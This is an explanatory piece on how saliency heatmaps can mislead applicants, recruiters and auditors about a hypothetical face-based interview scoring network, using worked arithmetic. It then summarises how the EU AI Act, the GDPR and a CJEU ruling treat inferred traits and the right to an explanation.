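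A face heatmap is more like the bar exam charts in this respect. A network can infer sex or ethnicity from features spread across the whole face, so no single patch represents either of them. People looking at the map would not see the clue that helped participants notice bias in the loan model. Heatmaps may therefore not make people suspicious of an unfair model, though no experiment here tested this on faces.

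### A score from a video interview

Suppose that a company uses a network to score applicants' conscientiousness from a recorded interview, and invites everyone who scores at least 65 out of 100. The network learned from strangers' ratings of people on video. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it uses only three features:

$$f = 40 + 12g + 20s + 15l$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the applicant wears glasses and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the strength of the smile from 0 to 1, and $l$ is how bright the applicant's skin looks in the video, also from 0 to 1. One applicant wears no glasses and has a smile of 0.4 and a brightness of 0.4. Their score is 40 + 0 + 8 + 6 = 54, and the company rejects them.

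The explanation depends on the baseline. One possible baseline is a dark face with no glasses and no smile, which scores 40. Another is the face of a typical successful applicant, with glasses, a smile and a brightness of 0.6, which scores 73.

| Feature | Compared with the dark, unsmiling face | Compared with a typical successful applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0 | −12 |
| Smile | +8 | −4 |
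| Skin brightness | +6 | −3 |
| Sum | +14 | −19 |

Suppose the company's software uses the first baseline and shows absolute values. The mouth is the brightest area, the skin is fainter, and the missing glasses don't appear.

**The applicant** sees that the mouth is bright in the explanation of their rejection and concludes that smiling was a mistake. But the smile added eight points, and a full smile would have raised the score to 66 and secured an invitation. Wearing glasses would also have secured one. The applicant doesn't know the sign of the attribution scores, the comparison with 65, or which feature lowered their score the most compared with successful applicants. They may also not know that the score predicts a stranger's impression of them rather than their conscientiousness.

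The recruiter sees from the map that the network used the face and not the bookshelf behind it, and concludes that it judged the person much as an experienced interviewer would. The map may be right about which part of the image mattered, but it contains no evidence that people who smile more work harder. To find out, the recruiter would need to compare scores with the later performance of people the company hired, ideally including some with low scores. A recruiter who already had doubts about the applicant may be especially easy to convince, since people in the loan study trusted decisions they agreed with.

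**The auditor** looks for unequal treatment in the maps of thousands of applicants. Suppose skin brightness averages 0.6 for light-skinned applicants and 0.3 for dark-skinned ones. The network then gives dark-skinned applicants 4.5 points less, on average, for the same smile and glasses. But the maps assign nine points to skin for light-skinned applicants and only 4.5 for dark-skinned ones. An auditor who compared the maps could conclude that skin matters less for dark-skinned applicants, even though skin brightness is the reason they score lower.

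The auditor could find the gap without a heatmap by comparing average scores between groups. They could then brighten the faces in the same videos and run the network again to see how much of the gap comes from brightness. Both checks need access to the scores or the model, which an applicant normally doesn't have.

A signed map with the typical successful applicant as the baseline would have been much more useful to the applicant. But even that map would only show −12 around the eyes, not that glasses were the reason.

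### What EU law says about inferred traits

The EU's AI Act treats systems differently depending on what they are meant to infer and where people use them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, explain how the Commission would apply these rules. The guidelines, which are not final, cover most of the predictions discussed here.

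The Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to sort individuals by race, sex life or sexual orientation, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or union membership. A company that sorted people by the political orientation predicted from their faces would break the law, even though such predictions are weak. The definition refers to assigning people to categories. Anyone who selected people using a model that returns only a position on a left–right scale would also be doing this, because they would need a cut-off, which creates categories.

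This list does not include personality, but the Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) reported in August that the Act bans tools that infer personality traits and assign people scores. The Act mentions personality in two other bans, on certain kinds of social scoring and on predicting crime from profiling or personality alone. An ordinary interview score doesn't clearly fit either ban, so the newspaper's summary seems too broad.

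Inferring emotions at work is also banned, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets emotions broadly and says companies can't avoid the rules by calling emotions attitudes. Its draft stresses the weak bargaining position of job candidates, which suggests the ban covers interviews. A tool that scored an applicant's enthusiasm from facial expressions would probably be illegal.

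The conscientiousness network is a harder case. Using a smile to infer happiness is emotion recognition, but merely detecting the smile is not. The definition depends on the system's purpose, and this network's stated purpose is to predict a personality rating. A heatmap that marks the mouth would not show whether the network infers an emotion in the process.

The network would still be high-risk because it evaluates job candidates. One of the draft's examples is a system that scores applicants' spoken answers, possibly from video. A system can be high-risk if it appreciably influences the final decision, even if a person makes that decision. Some systems with a minor role are exempt, but systems that profile people never are, and predicting someone's personality to judge their suitability is profiling.

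| What the system infers | Treatment under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Political opinions, race, religion, sexual orientation and the other listed traits, from biometric data | Banned, with narrow exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Emotions at work, from biometric data | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Emotions in most other settings, from biometric data | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
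| Health or ethnic origin, to categorise people from biometric data | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Personality, to evaluate job candidates | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Age, to keep children away from restricted products | Not high-risk as biometric categorisation | – |

The later date comes from an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July and cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the change. Before the amendment, duties for high-risk systems in biometrics and employment were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Brussels Times article still gives the old date for hiring tools.

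### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a company bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Article doesn't mention heatmaps or any other technique. A heatmap of the applicant's face would not meet this requirement on its own, because it doesn't show the cut-off of 65 or what the recruiter did with the score.

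The date from which applicants can use this right is less clear. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for listed parts, which don't include Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until 2 December 2027. An applicant rejected before then may struggle to rely on the right.

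The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to personality scores, because they are personal data. It gives special protection to data revealing political opinions, ethnic origin, health and several other characteristics, but personality is not one of them. It also restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

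In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this information must include, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It said that people can ask for the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. This amounts to requiring explanations to be faithful as well as clear. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. For example, the rejected applicant could be told that they would have scored 66 if they had worn glasses in the same interview.
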